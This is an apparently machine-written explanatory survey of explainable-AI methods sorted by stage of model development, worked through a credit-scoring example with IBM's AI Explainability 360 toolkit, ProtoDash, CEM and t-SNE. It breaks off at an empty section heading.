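# Explainable AI methods by stage of model development: taxonomies, toolkits and evaluation

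## Basic terms and the three stages at which a model can be explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops methods to help people understand why an AI system behaves as it does. Most of the work concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such a program can be highly accurate even when its developers cannot say why it treated one case differently from another. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system's behaviour to people in terms they can understand. Many writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms.

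*Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019) traces the problem of explaining models from the expert systems of the 1970s, through the neural networks of the 1980s, to the recommender systems of the 2000s. Interest faded while researchers concentrated on predictive power, then returned as complex models came into use in lending, medicine and criminal justice.

Some systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of postal-code sorting, which people have used long enough to trust despite its faults. They attribute the need for explanation to what they call incompleteness, meaning that people often cannot specify everything they want from a system. For example, a bank may want a model that does not discriminate but be unable to list every form discrimination could take. Nobody can tell from accuracy alone whether the model discriminates, so somebody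 has to examine the reasons behind its predictions.

### The credit case

In December 2017 FICO, a US credit-scoring company, published a set of real, anonymised loan applications and challenged outside teams to build models that were both accurate and explainable. Its older scoring formulas produced a reason with every decision. Machine learning could be more accurate, but the company held that lenders could not adopt it without explanations, because it would not meet regulatory requirements, as Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reported.

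The loans are home equity lines of credit, which let a borrower draw money up to a limit with a home as collateral. The limit depends on the home's market value minus what the owner still owes on it. The credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360, a free software toolkit from IBM Research, describes 10,459 applications for lines of $5,000 to $150,000. Each applicant has 23 *features*, which are numbers from a credit report, such as the number of satisfactory accounts (credit agreements with on-time payments), the months since the last missed payment, and the share of the credit-card limit in use. Another column records the outcome as "Bad" if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind at some point in the two years after the account opened, and "Good" otherwise.

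A *model* is a procedure that turns the features into a *prediction*, here Good or Bad. In *training*, a computer adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. Developers hold back some applications so they can test the model on people whose data was not used in training. Since 5,459 of the applicants turned out Bad, a model that always predicted Bad would be right about 52% of the time. The tutorial's neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums, was right on 72.2% of the held-back applications. The network has only 262 adjustable numbers. Anyone with access can print them all, but that would not give a rejected applicant a usable reason for the decision.

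Researchers have kept using the data. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), for instance, includes it in experiments on explanations meant to help people reverse a decision. The 23 features include neither race nor sex, but *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out that debt and savings levels affect credit scores and can put Black and Hispanic applicants at a systematic disadvantage. An explanation in terms of these features can therefore be accurate without mentioning ethnicity.

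### Four pairs of terms

A *local* explanation concerns one prediction, and a *global* explanation concerns the behaviour of the whole model. In the tutorial, for example, the neural network rated applicant 1272 Bad. A local explanation is that the rating would have been Good with a consolidated risk score of 81 instead of 65 (higher is safer), an average account age of 66 months instead of 52, and about 21 satisfactory accounts instead of 17. This explanation combines all three changes, and the tutorial does not show that any one of them would be enough. A global explanation of a lending model might be that predicted risk rises with the number of recent credit inquiries for all applicants. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that local explanations suit a person who needs a justification for one decision, while global ones suit scientific work or a search for bias.

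A *directly interpretable* model is simple enough for its intended reader to follow without help. The tutorial trains one that predicts Bad if the risk score is 75 or lower and the applicant has at most 17 satisfactory accounts, or if the risk score is 72 or lower and the applicant has more than 17. It was right on 69.7% of the test applications, 2.5 percentage points below the network. Anyone can check by hand that applicant 1272, with a score of 65 and 17 accounts, meets the first condition.

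A *post-hoc* explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model after training. The three changes for applicant 1272 are an example. They differ from what the rule set implies for the same person, for whom a risk score of 76 would have been enough. Neither account is wrong, because they concern different models and an explanation holds only for the model it explains.

Whether a model counts as directly interpretable depends on its size and on who has to read it. In their conference tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Kim and Doshi-Velez asked the audience to follow decision trees (branching series of yes-or-no questions) and to clap or stomp when they reached the answer. The first tree had three questions. A later one had more than twenty, and the presenters then asked whether anyone could explain its overall logic.

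A *model-specific* method works on only one kind of model. For example, the credit tutorial also trains a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and its weights can be read directly. The share of the credit limit in use has a main weight of −0.55, which pushes the result towards Bad. A neural network has no such weight for each feature, so this method doesn't work on it. A *model-agnostic* method works on any kind of model. For example, one could lower applicant 1272's credit use from 57% to 30%, run the model again and compare the two outputs.

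The last pair of terms describes how much access a method needs to the model. A *black-box* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor who can submit test applications could use one. A *white-box* method also needs the model's internals. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced IBM's toolkit, classes the method behind applicant 1272's three changes as white-box, so the bank could run it but the applicant could not. Black-box methods are generally model-agnostic too, so in practice people don't always distinguish the two terms. People also use "black-box model" more loosely to mean a model whose workings people cannot follow, whatever method they then apply to it.

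### Before, during and after training

Carvalho and colleagues first classify methods by when they apply. *Pre-model* methods apply to the data alone, usually before anyone has chosen a model, and include summary statistics, plots and clustering. *In-model* interpretability is built into the model, often through constraints such as a small number of features. *Post-model* methods are applied after training. The survey describes in-model methods as directly interpretable and model-specific, and post-model methods as post-hoc and mostly model-agnostic.

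The three-stage scheme has been credited to a 2018 tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez at the computer vision conference CVPR in Salt Lake City. The tutorial's programme lists a forty-minute introductory talk by Kim. Kim and Doshi-Velez had already used the division in 2017, when their slides sorted methods into "before building any model", "building a new model" and "after building a model". On the next slide, they warned that the categories are not mutually exclusive.

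IBM's toolkit supports this warning. Arya and colleagues list ProtoDash, an algorithm that picks representative examples, under methods for explaining data. In the credit tutorial, however, it runs after training, to justify the network's approval of applicant 8 by finding five earlier applicants whom the network also rated Good. The algorithm behind the two-clause rule set can also change stage. If a developer trains it on the network's predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, it produces a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the original and that people read in its place. The stage therefore depends on how someone uses a method, so a catalogue that assigns each algorithm to one stage will sometimes mislead.

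Dividing the methods by stage is useful because a developer can change different things at each stage. Before training, the developer can still change the data. For example, the FICO file contains codes that look like ordinary numbers. According to *TIP* (2017), −9 means that no credit history exists, and −7 means that a condition, such as a missed payment, never arose. In *FICO-HELOC-cleaned*, Feurer (2023) removed the 588 rows that contained only −9, which left 9,871 applications.

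The −7 code is more misleading. In the column for months since the last missed payment it is a good sign, but as an ordinary number it is close to the values for very recent missed payments. The tutorial seems to change it to 0 when preparing the data for the neural network. Applicant 1272's record shows 100% of accounts free of missed payments, but also 0 months since the most recent missed payment. For the rule-based models, the same tutorial avoids this confusion by marking these codes as missing values. A developer who looks at the data first can easily make that correction.

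The developer can shape the model during training. The tutorial's rule-learning algorithm penalises extra clauses and conditions, and it produced a rule set with two clauses. The developer can also force predictions to move in one direction as a feature rises, so that one more satisfactory account can never count against an applicant. The tutorial's data dictionary lists an expected direction for 18 of the 23 features. Two of these entries appear to be reversed, since they list risk as falling when the number of accounts that were ever 60 or 90 days late rises. A developer who applied the list without checking it would build a model that rewards late payment.

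After training, developers can change only how the model is explained, unless they return to an earlier stage. They can choose the explanation method, how many features to mention and who the explanation is for. Applicant 1272 stays rejected whatever they choose. If an explanation reveals a fault, fixing it requires correcting the data or the model and training again.

Post-model explanations also risk misdescribing the model. An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model does. Kim and Doshi-Velez list this kind of mismatch among the limitations of surrogate models. It doesn't arise when a rule set makes the decisions itself, because the rule set is both the explanation and the model. Pre-model summaries describe the data regardless of which model is used later, so they cannot show why the network and the rule set would disagree about someone.

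### Three levels of evaluation

Explanations need testing too. Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that much of the field relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation that differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

The cheapest level, *functionally-grounded* evaluation, involves no people. A researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule set, and compares methods on it. A computer can repeat the measurement as often as needed and even optimise for it. The result shows only that one method beats another on the proxy, so Kim and Doshi-Velez ask whether a model with five features would save more patients than one with ten. In their 2017 paper, they recommend this level mainly for types of model that experiments with people have already validated. They also allow it for immature methods and where such experiments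 would be unethical.

*Human-grounded* evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. A participant might see the two-clause rule set and an applicant's file, then work out the model's prediction or say what would have to change for a Good rating. The researcher pays for participants' time and may need ethics approval, but does not have to recruit experts. Success shows that people can follow this form of explanation, but not whether a loan officer would make better decisions with it.

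*Application-grounded* evaluation has domain experts do the real task with the explanations. For example, loan officers would assess loan applications, and the researcher would count the errors they caught or the discrimination they prevented. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is explanations written by human colleagues. This evaluation provides strong evidence because it measures how well the system serves its intended purpose. It is also slow and expensive, and results are hard to compare across applications. In research on language-processing models, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that such studies were rare for that reason.

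The credit challenge shows how much the choice of participants matters. FICO scored entries on how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who had domain knowledge but not the model's prediction, and on how long that person took to go through them. Doshi-Velez and Kim count a test in which experts do part of the real task as application-grounded, so this was a fairly strong test by their standard. But the participants were neither applicants nor loan officers, so a high score is weak evidence that the explanations would be useful to either group.

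A proxy score becomes meaningful once studies at the more expensive levels of evaluation show that it tracks how well people perform. Doshi-Velez and Kim left finding such links as an open problem, and three years later *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) still described the literature on evaluation metrics as scarce.

Any test therefore has to start with the intended reader. The AI Explainability 360 tutorial uses different methods for a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer. *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (Davis, Lo and colleagues, 2023) also sets out separate requirements for the different parties to a credit decision. The table matches stages, methods and readers for the credit case.

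| Stage | Object explained | Example method | Typical reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-model | The applications and their coding | Summary statistics and plots | Data scientist |
| In-model | The whole model | Two-clause rule set | Data scientist, regulator |
| Post-model | One decision | Small changes that would reverse a rejection | Applicant |
| Post-model | One decision | Similar earlier applicants | Loan officer |
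| Post-model | The whole trained model | Surrogate model | Bank executive |

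## Choosing a kind of explanation from the question being asked

A loan officer, a refused applicant and a bank executive can each need a different explanation of the same credit model. Arya and colleagues therefore arranged explanation methods in a small decision tree. A person answers a question at each fork about the explanation they want, and the last answer leads to a group of methods. The paper describes readers using the tree themselves, but Arya and colleagues expect that a data scientist will usually do it for them.

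### The forks in the tree

The first split in the tree is between static and interactive explanations. A static explanation does not change in response to the reader, while an interactive one lets the reader ask for more detail or another kind of explanation, for instance in a dialogue. Arya and colleagues found little research on interactive explanations, and the toolkit had no interactive method in 2019, so all their examples follow the static branch.

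The next choice is whether to explain the data or the model. Someone who wants to know what the loan applications contain takes the data branch, while someone with a question about predictions takes the model branch and then chooses between a local and a global explanation.

For a global explanation, the choice depends on whether the bank can still choose its model. If so, it can train a directly interpretable one. The credit tutorial for AI Explainability 360 suggests this approach for its data scientist, who may have to present the model to managers, a lending expert or a regulator before the bank uses it. A bank that wants to keep its existing model needs a post-hoc explanation, which can be a surrogate model or a visualisation, such as a plot of how predicted risk changes with one feature.

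A local explanation can come from a post-hoc method or from a self-explaining model, which produces a reason along with each prediction. Local post-hoc methods either show samples, which are other cases from the data, or identify features of the applicant's own record.

The paths in the paper leave out local explanations from directly interpretable models, because they reach such models only through the global branch. For example, if a bank makes its decisions with the two-clause rule set, a refused applicant can read the clause that matched their file. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, notes that people may be able to trace a single decision even through a decision tree that is too large to understand as a whole.

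### Three readers at one bank

Arya and colleagues imagine a bank that uses both models and business rules to decide on loans and wants to change that process as little as possible. Its loan officer has to judge whether the model's recommendations are justified. For an approved applicant called Alice, the officer follows the taxonomy's branches "static", "model", "local", "post-hoc" and "samples" to ProtoDash, a method that finds similar earlier applicants who were also successful.

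The toolkit's web demonstration uses the FICO data to show the same method on an applicant called Robert. ProtoDash returns three earlier applicants who all defaulted, James, Danielle and Franklin, with similarity scores of 0.690, 0.114 and 0.108. The officer in the demonstration notices that Robert, like the others, had a credit inquiry within the past month, and decides to refuse him for now.

The match is relevant because the tutorial's weighted-rule model also penalises a recent inquiry. But the same table contains reasons for doubt. Robert's risk score is 78, while the others have 71, 72 and 69. He uses 21% of his credit limit, while Franklin uses 85%. A different model, the two-clause rule set, would rate Robert Good and the three earlier applicants Bad. An officer who reads only the highlighted similarities could easily become too confident in the refusal.

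Two international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2025), distinguished rationales from justifications in the March draft of a specification on explainability. A *rationale* is information on which the system based its decision. A *justification* is information that would be sufficient for the decision, whether or not the system used it. Similar past cases are a justification, because ProtoDash finds them by comparing applicants' records. They can support a recommendation without showing how the network arrived at it.

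The officer can also use TED (Teaching Explanations for Decisions), on the self-explaining branch, if past loan officers wrote down their reasons and the bank kept them with the training data. TED learns to predict both the outcome and the reason in the officers' own terms. Few datasets contain such reasons, so to demonstrate TED, Arya and colleagues had to generate 10,000 artificial employee records and label them with 25 hand-written rules about who was likely to leave a company.

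Bob, whose application the bank refused, wants to know why and what he could do about it. His path matches the officer's until the last fork, where he chooses features and reaches the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM). CEM looks for a minimal set of values in his record that would be enough for the same decision, and for a minimal change that would have led to a different one. The second resembles a *counterfactual explanation*, a small change to the input that would have changed the decision.

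The three changes for applicant 1272 came from this method. They are more useful as a description of the model than as advice to the applicant, because applicants cannot set their own consolidated risk score. The other two changes, about four more satisfactory accounts and a higher average account age, conflict because newly opened accounts lower the average at first. So "what would have changed the decision?" and "what should I do now?" are separate questions, although the tree has a single branch for both.

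The bank executive cares less about individual applicants than about whether the model generally relies on sensible factors. Since the model is already in use, the path is static, model, global, post-hoc and surrogate. Arya and colleagues recommend ProfWeight, and mention the alternative of training the rule-learning algorithm from the credit tutorial on the existing model's predictions.

A rule set trained to copy the predictions of the bank's model seems a better fit for the executive's question than ProfWeight. ProfWeight uses a neural network to decide how much each training example should count, then retrains a simple model on the reweighted examples to make it more accurate. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes a semiconductor manufacturer that used ProfWeight to improve a decision tree's performance by about 13%. The engineers then acted on what the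 tree showed them and produced 1.3% more wafers within specification. They wanted a good model that they could read, whereas the executive wants to know about a model the bank already has.

### Four questions from a validation team

Large financial institutions often have one team that builds models and another that checks them. After the toolkit came out, one institution asked IBM to train its data scientists. The team set itself four questions to answer for each model, and Arya and colleagues matched each question to methods in the toolkit.

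| Question | Kind of explanation | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most to the model's decisions in general? | Global | Rule sets, weighted rules, ProfWeight |
| Which features drove the decision on this input? | Local, by features | LIME, SHAP |
| Which minimal changes to the features would alter the decision? | Local, contrastive | CEM, and a version of it for complex images |
| Do similar inputs produce the same decision? | Local, by samples | ProtoDash |

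LIME and SHAP produce *feature attributions*, which are scores for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. LIME fits a simple model around one case to get these scores, while SHAP divides the prediction among the features with a formula from game theory.

These questions are far more useful to a developer than a general request to explain the model. But Arya and colleagues acknowledge that the toolkit inspired some of them, which makes them weaker evidence that it covers what banks want to know. A team that has already seen a list of methods tends to ask questions those methods can answer.

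Two of the matches also need care. A rule set shows which features matter to the bank's model only if it is a surrogate for that model. Otherwise it shows which features predict repayment. ProtoDash is a more doubtful match for the question about similar inputs. In the credit tutorial, it searches only among earlier applicants with the same label as the current one, so it can't find the similar applicant with the opposite decision that the validation team is looking for. The team would have to search among all applicants and then compare the decisions.

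The same paper gives some evidence that the kind of explanation matters to readers. A corporate IT division used a language-processing model to sort customer complaints into a few hundred categories. The model was right almost 95% of the time, but staff distrusted it because nobody could explain its errors. Experts judged about 80% of CEM's explanations of misclassified complaints reasonable, compared with 40% for an earlier approach that resembled LIME. This favours contrastive explanations for that audience but does not establish that they were more faithful to the model.

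### Methods that fit several categories

The tree works best when each method has one obvious place, but many methods do not. Gradient methods are a large exception to Carvalho and colleagues' pairing of post-model with model-agnostic. A gradient measures how much a model's output would change after a tiny change to each input. Computing it requires access to the inside of a trained network, and it is no use on the two-clause rule set, because a tiny change to the risk score almost never changes the output. Gradient methods are therefore post-model and model-specific. CEM is another exception because it is a white-box method.

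The March ISO/IEC draft has separate names for the two senses of "black box". A *closed box* is a model with limited access, and an *opaque box* is a model that people cannot follow. The credit network is opaque to everybody. It is also closed to Bob, but not to the bank.

Arya and colleagues classify ProtoDash as a data method in the toolkit's code but as a local post-hoc method in the tree. The classifications differ because they wrote the code before drawing up the tree, and organised it around the steps of building a model.

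Speith looked for the causes of such disagreements in eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. He chose them as representative of the field, without a systematic search. The papers generally distinguish directly interpretable models from post-hoc methods, local from global explanations, and model-agnostic from model-specific methods. Beyond that, he found four ways of building a taxonomy, each useful to different people.

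One way to sort methods is by how they get information out of a model, for example by changing its inputs slightly or using its gradients. Speith recommends this to researchers who want to invent new methods. People choosing a method for an application are better off sorting by result, such as feature scores, surrogate models or examples, because they usually know what their users need. Each of these approaches is based mainly on a single paper in his sample.

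Five of the papers use the conceptual approach, which describes each method along several separate dimensions. It suits people who want an overview of the field, including those who work across disciplines. However, it can produce too many dimensions, and one paper lists more than thirty. The remaining four papers mix the approaches. They start with the stage and end with four categories: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

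Speith thinks the mixed taxonomies are best for newcomers, partly because they cover so many methods, but he warns readers to treat them with caution. LIME could go in all four places in the final row, although the row looks like a choice between alternatives, because it builds a simpler model, scores features, can display the scores as a picture and explains one prediction at a time.

Inconsistent names make things worse. Some papers call surrogate models "explanation by simplification", which a newcomer could take to mean simplifying the original model. Papers with similar categories also disagree about individual methods. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both attribute a neural network's output to its inputs, but one taxonomy in the review classifies only DeepLIFT as perturbing inputs, while another classifies only Integrated Gradients that way. Integrated Gradients partly fits both categories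 because it computes gradients at a series of altered inputs, so a scheme that allows only one category per method cannot fully describe it.

Speith proposes three remedies:

- a combined taxonomy that gives each property its own dimension and lets a method have several values in some of them
- a searchable database of methods classified in this way
- decision trees for choosing a method, with different trees for different fields of application

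He took the last idea from Arya and colleagues, but would let the same question appear in more than one branch so that several paths could lead to the same method, which would deal with ProtoDash. He also suggests that a tree for very high-stakes decisions might leave out some methods, because post-hoc explanations can be unfaithful.

*A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2023) merges the terms of more than 50 surveys into one scheme and uses it to classify more than 50 methods. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites Speith's concern about confusion and, to keep overlap small, sorts methods into three stages: pre-modelling, interpretable design and post-modelling. These stages are easier to remember than a large taxonomy, but they leave it unclear where ProtoDash belongs. It is probably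 safer for a bank to record several properties of each method it uses. For CEM, it would record that the method is applied after training, needs access to the model's internals, explains one decision and returns changes to features.

### Language models and longer life cycles

The credit network is trained once, but a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word, is trained several times. *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) gives the usual sequence as pretraining on a large body of text, then alignment, then inference. During alignment, developers *fine-tune* the model, meaning they train it further on particular tasks or with human feedback. Inference is when people use the model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists six stages: data preparation, model preparation, training, alignment, inference and evaluation. That survey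 organises theories of how language models work, so its stages indicate where to look for an explanation but do not each come with a method.

When a model is trained more than once, "before" and "after" become ambiguous. Suppose a bank buys a pretrained language model and fine-tunes it to summarise loan files. If its staff examine the model before fine-tuning, their work is post-model for pretraining and pre-model for fine-tuning. They can still correct the loan files they will train on, but not the text the supplier used. The three stages still work if the bank specifies which round of training it means.

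Timing also limits how much interpretability a buyer can build into a model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a training recipe that adds labels for human concepts to the training data, adds interpretability terms to the training objective, and scores the finished model on interpretability as well as on its task. The recipe is meant for pretraining, when the model first forms its internal representations. Fine-tuning only rearranges existing representations, so a bank that only fine-tunes would get weaker guarantees.

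Some research fits none of the three stages well. In developmental interpretability, the subject of *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers study copies of a model saved at intervals during training to see how its internal mechanisms form and change. They don't have to build anything into the model, and they can analyse each saved copy much as they would a finished one. The term "in-model" normally covers both the time of training and the design of the model, but this research concerns only the time of training.

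Explanations that a model writes while people are using it are also hard to classify by stage. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts methods by the language model's architecture instead. It reports that methods for models that only generate text often prompt the model to set out its reasoning. This happens after training, but there is no separate explanation method in the usual sense, so the self-explaining branch of the 2019 tree fits these explanations better than "post-model" does. The model's written reasons still need to be tested for faithfulness.

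Language models may also help fill the tree's interactive branch. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) propose an assistant built on a language model that would run various explanation tools and put the results into terms suited to each user. Their framework covers the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, its quality and the communication channel. They argue that most existing methods address only the model's output.

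The framework comes with a bank of 112 questions. The paper's example of a handover between engineers and decision-makers shows why a wider range is useful. The decision-makers want to know whether they can trust the data sources in all operating conditions, and they can't learn that from a ranking of features. But the framework's three user groups are data scientists, data analysts and domain experts, which leaves out the refused applicant, who neither builds the model nor makes decisions with it.

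"Life cycle" can also refer to the development of software rather than of a model. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Software Development Lifecycle*, Arora, Girija and colleagues (2025) sort explanation methods by the phases of writing software with the help of AI, from gathering requirements to maintenance. They recommend LIME and SHAP for the requirements phase, even though both methods need a trained model. An early phase in their scheme is early in the software's development, and the model that helps the programmers may have been finished long before.

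ISO/IEC published the final version of their specification, TS 6254, in September 2025. It is voluntary guidance, intended partly to help organisations comply with regulations on explainability. It lists ten kinds of stakeholder, including the "AI subject", who in the credit case would be the applicant. It divides the AI life cycle into eight stages: inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation, and retirement.

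Half of these stages come after deployment, a period that the three-stage scheme does not divide. The difference matters to a lender that retrains its model on new applications, because explanations of the old model may not hold for the new one. For verification and validation, ISO/IEC also distinguish evaluating explanations from using them to evaluate the system. A bank needs to evaluate its explanations before it can rely on them to evaluate the system.

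However, the specification classifies methods using a separate taxonomy of properties rather than the life cycle. These properties include the audience's expertise, the form of the explanation, the technical approach and the access a method requires. This taxonomy is close to the combined one that Speith recommended. A developer can use it to start from what the reader needs and then rule out methods that require more access than is available.

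## Explaining the data before a model is trained

Before a bank trains a credit model, its data scientist can learn a lot about the loan file and still has time to correct it. A sensible order of work is:

1. summarise each feature
2. look for gaps and imbalance
3. plot the applicants in two dimensions
4. pick out representative and unusual applicants
5. write down where the data came from and what it leaves out

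According to *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025), the statistician John Tukey described the aims of such work as *exploratory data analysis* in the 1970s. The analyst starts without a hypothesis and looks for anything unexpected. Any pattern found this way still needs a separate test, because anyone who looks at enough charts will find one by chance.

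### Summaries, gaps and imbalance

The analyst looks at each feature's lowest and highest values, average, spread and histogram. In the FICO file, the −7 codes would be visible in the lowest values but not in the average. If one applicant missed a payment 20 months ago, another missed one 30 months ago and two others have the code −7, the average is 9 months, which describes none of them.

A dataset can be missing people as well as values. The outcome column records whether borrowers fell behind after their accounts opened, so a lender must have accepted everyone in the file. The file has no outcomes for rejected applicants, although the bank will use its model on people like them.

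Imbalance matters because a rare outcome makes accuracy misleading. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses a set of 284,807 financial transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. A model that labelled every transaction legitimate would be right 99.8% of the time and catch no fraud. The FICO outcomes are almost evenly split. Few lenders could stay in business if half their borrowers fell 90 days behind, so the data are probably not a random sample, and a model trained on them may overstate the risk of an ordinary applicant.

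### Plotting the applicants in two dimensions

Twenty-three features are too many to plot with one axis each, so analysts use methods that reduce the number of dimensions. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) replaces the original features with new axes, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first axis is the direction in which the applicants vary most. The second is the direction, at right angles to the first, in which they vary most. Among all methods that use weighted sums, PCA keeps the most variation for a given number of axes.

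The weights make a PCA plot fairly easy to read. If the first axis gave large weights to account age and the number of accounts, applicants at one end would have long credit histories. The analyst should put the features on a common scale first, or a feature with large numbers will dominate. The plot shows only the variation that its two axes keep, so it also helps to check how much that is. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that PCA and similar methods were far more common in biology, chemistry, physics and business than the more complicated alternatives.

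The best known of those alternatives is *t-SNE* (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008. It aims to keep neighbours together. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, set out the steps. For each applicant i, the algorithm turns the distance d to every other applicant j into a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all other applicants

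The probability is high for close neighbours and almost zero for distant applicants. The user chooses a *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts σᵢ to match. It then places the points on the page, computes a second set of similarities proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points step by step to make the two sets agree as closely as it can. The measure of mismatch rises sharply when two true neighbours are separated, but only slightly when two distant applicants are placed close together, so the plot tends to preserve neighbourhoods better than long distances.

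Because σᵢ adapts to how crowded each region is, t-SNE also evens out the sizes of clusters. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the two appeared about the same size. In another test, 500 random points appeared to form distinct clusters at a perplexity of 2 but not at 30.

Bergam and colleagues proved that even a perfectly clustered plot does not show how strong the clusters are. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because the constant cancels out of the fraction above. With a large enough constant, all the data points become almost equally far apart, yet the plot still shows the original clusters.

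t-SNE also hides outliers. Each applicant's probabilities add up to 1 however far away the nearest neighbour is, so the algorithm places even an extreme case near other applicants. In a sample of 5,050 points from the fraud data, t-SNE mixed the 50 frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. PCA is therefore the better starting point for a lender looking for unusual applications.

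Li and Mossel's own result is more extreme but further from practice. They proved that for very many random points on a sphere with very many dimensions, the best possible t-SNE arrangement squeezes nearly all the points into a tiny region. The algorithm usually stops at a less than optimal arrangement, which may look more informative. A credit file with 23 features is also far from the conditions of the proof.

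For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers and interviewed researchers. They found that, despite warnings, people still use t-SNE and a similar method, UMAP, to judge distances between clusters. They blame limited knowledge of the methods and suggest, somewhat reluctantly, that software should choose the method for the user.

I think analysts can still use such plots. De Bodt and colleagues point out that they can expose duplicated records and wrong labels. For example, in a PCA plot of the original FICO file, the 588 rows that contain only −9 would all fall on the same point. The plot is safe to use here because an analyst could look up those rows in the original records and immediately see the cause.

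### Representative and unusual applicants

*Prototypes* are real records that each stand for many others in a dataset. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone oversimplify the data. Their method, MMD-critic, also selects *criticisms*, which are records that the prototypes represent badly.

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of cases differ. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that scores the similarity of two cases. A set of prototypes scores well if its members are similar to the data as a whole but not to each other. MMD-critic builds the set greedily, adding the case that most improves the score at each step. To find criticisms, it compares each case's average similarity to the whole dataset with its average similarity to the prototypes. It picks cases where the gap is large in either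 direction, and favours criticisms that differ from one another.

In a pilot study, people assigned a new animal picture to one of six groups. They were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 56% with all the pictures. Criticisms also slowed them down, from 1.04 to 1.37 minutes per question. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a journal-club talk on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) questioned the number of participants. The paper gives it as four and Kim and colleagues' slides as three, either of which is too few to show that criticisms help.

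Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, extended this work by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more, so that readers can see how much each one matters. Their algorithm chooses weights w to maximise

Σ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σ wⱼwₖKⱼₖ

where μⱼ is candidate j's average similarity to the data and Kⱼₖ is the similarity between candidates j and k. The first term rewards typical cases and the second penalises repetition.

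A made-up example shows how the choice works. Applicants A, B and C have average similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.30 to the file. A and B are near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. ProtoDash takes A first and gives it a weight of 0.60. It then subtracts what A already covers from the other two:

- B: 0.58 − 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.04
- C: 0.30 − 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.24

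ProtoDash picks C next, even though B is more typical. It then refits the weights of A and C together, to about 0.58 and 0.24. It continues until it has enough prototypes or another would add too little. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, works out the best weights for every remaining candidate before choosing one. On a retailer's data, ProtoDash was more than three times faster and almost as accurate.

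The prototypes can also come from one dataset and represent another. In the retail test, ProtoDash searched the regular customers for those who best represented members of the loyalty scheme. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of the top 100 joined the scheme the following year. This is a high proportion, since only 9,878 regular customers were known to have joined the year before, out of a customer base of roughly 80 million. The result shows that the prototypes resembled members, but not that reading them helped anyone understand the customers. If the second dataset is a single applicant, the algorithm returns similar past cases, which is how the credit tutorial uses it after training.

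For that use, Arya and colleagues added a score for how closely each feature of a prototype matches the applicant's:

exp(−|x − x′| / σ)

Here x is the applicant's value, x′ is the prototype's and σ is the feature's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. Robert, the refused applicant in the web demonstration, has a risk score of 78, and his closest match, James, has 71. With an illustrative σ of 10, their similarity score on this feature is exp(−0.7), or about 0.50. Identical values would give 1. If σ were 20, the similarity score would be about 0.70, because a seven-point gap counts for less when applicants' risk scores vary more.

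Arya and colleagues call this score feature importance, but similarity would be a better name. The formula uses neither the model nor the outcome, so a feature that the model ignores still scores 1 if the values match. Uncorrected codes also distort the score. Someone who has never missed a payment (coded −7) and someone who missed one this month (coded 0) are also seven apart, so with a σ of 10 they would score 0.50.

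### Learned features

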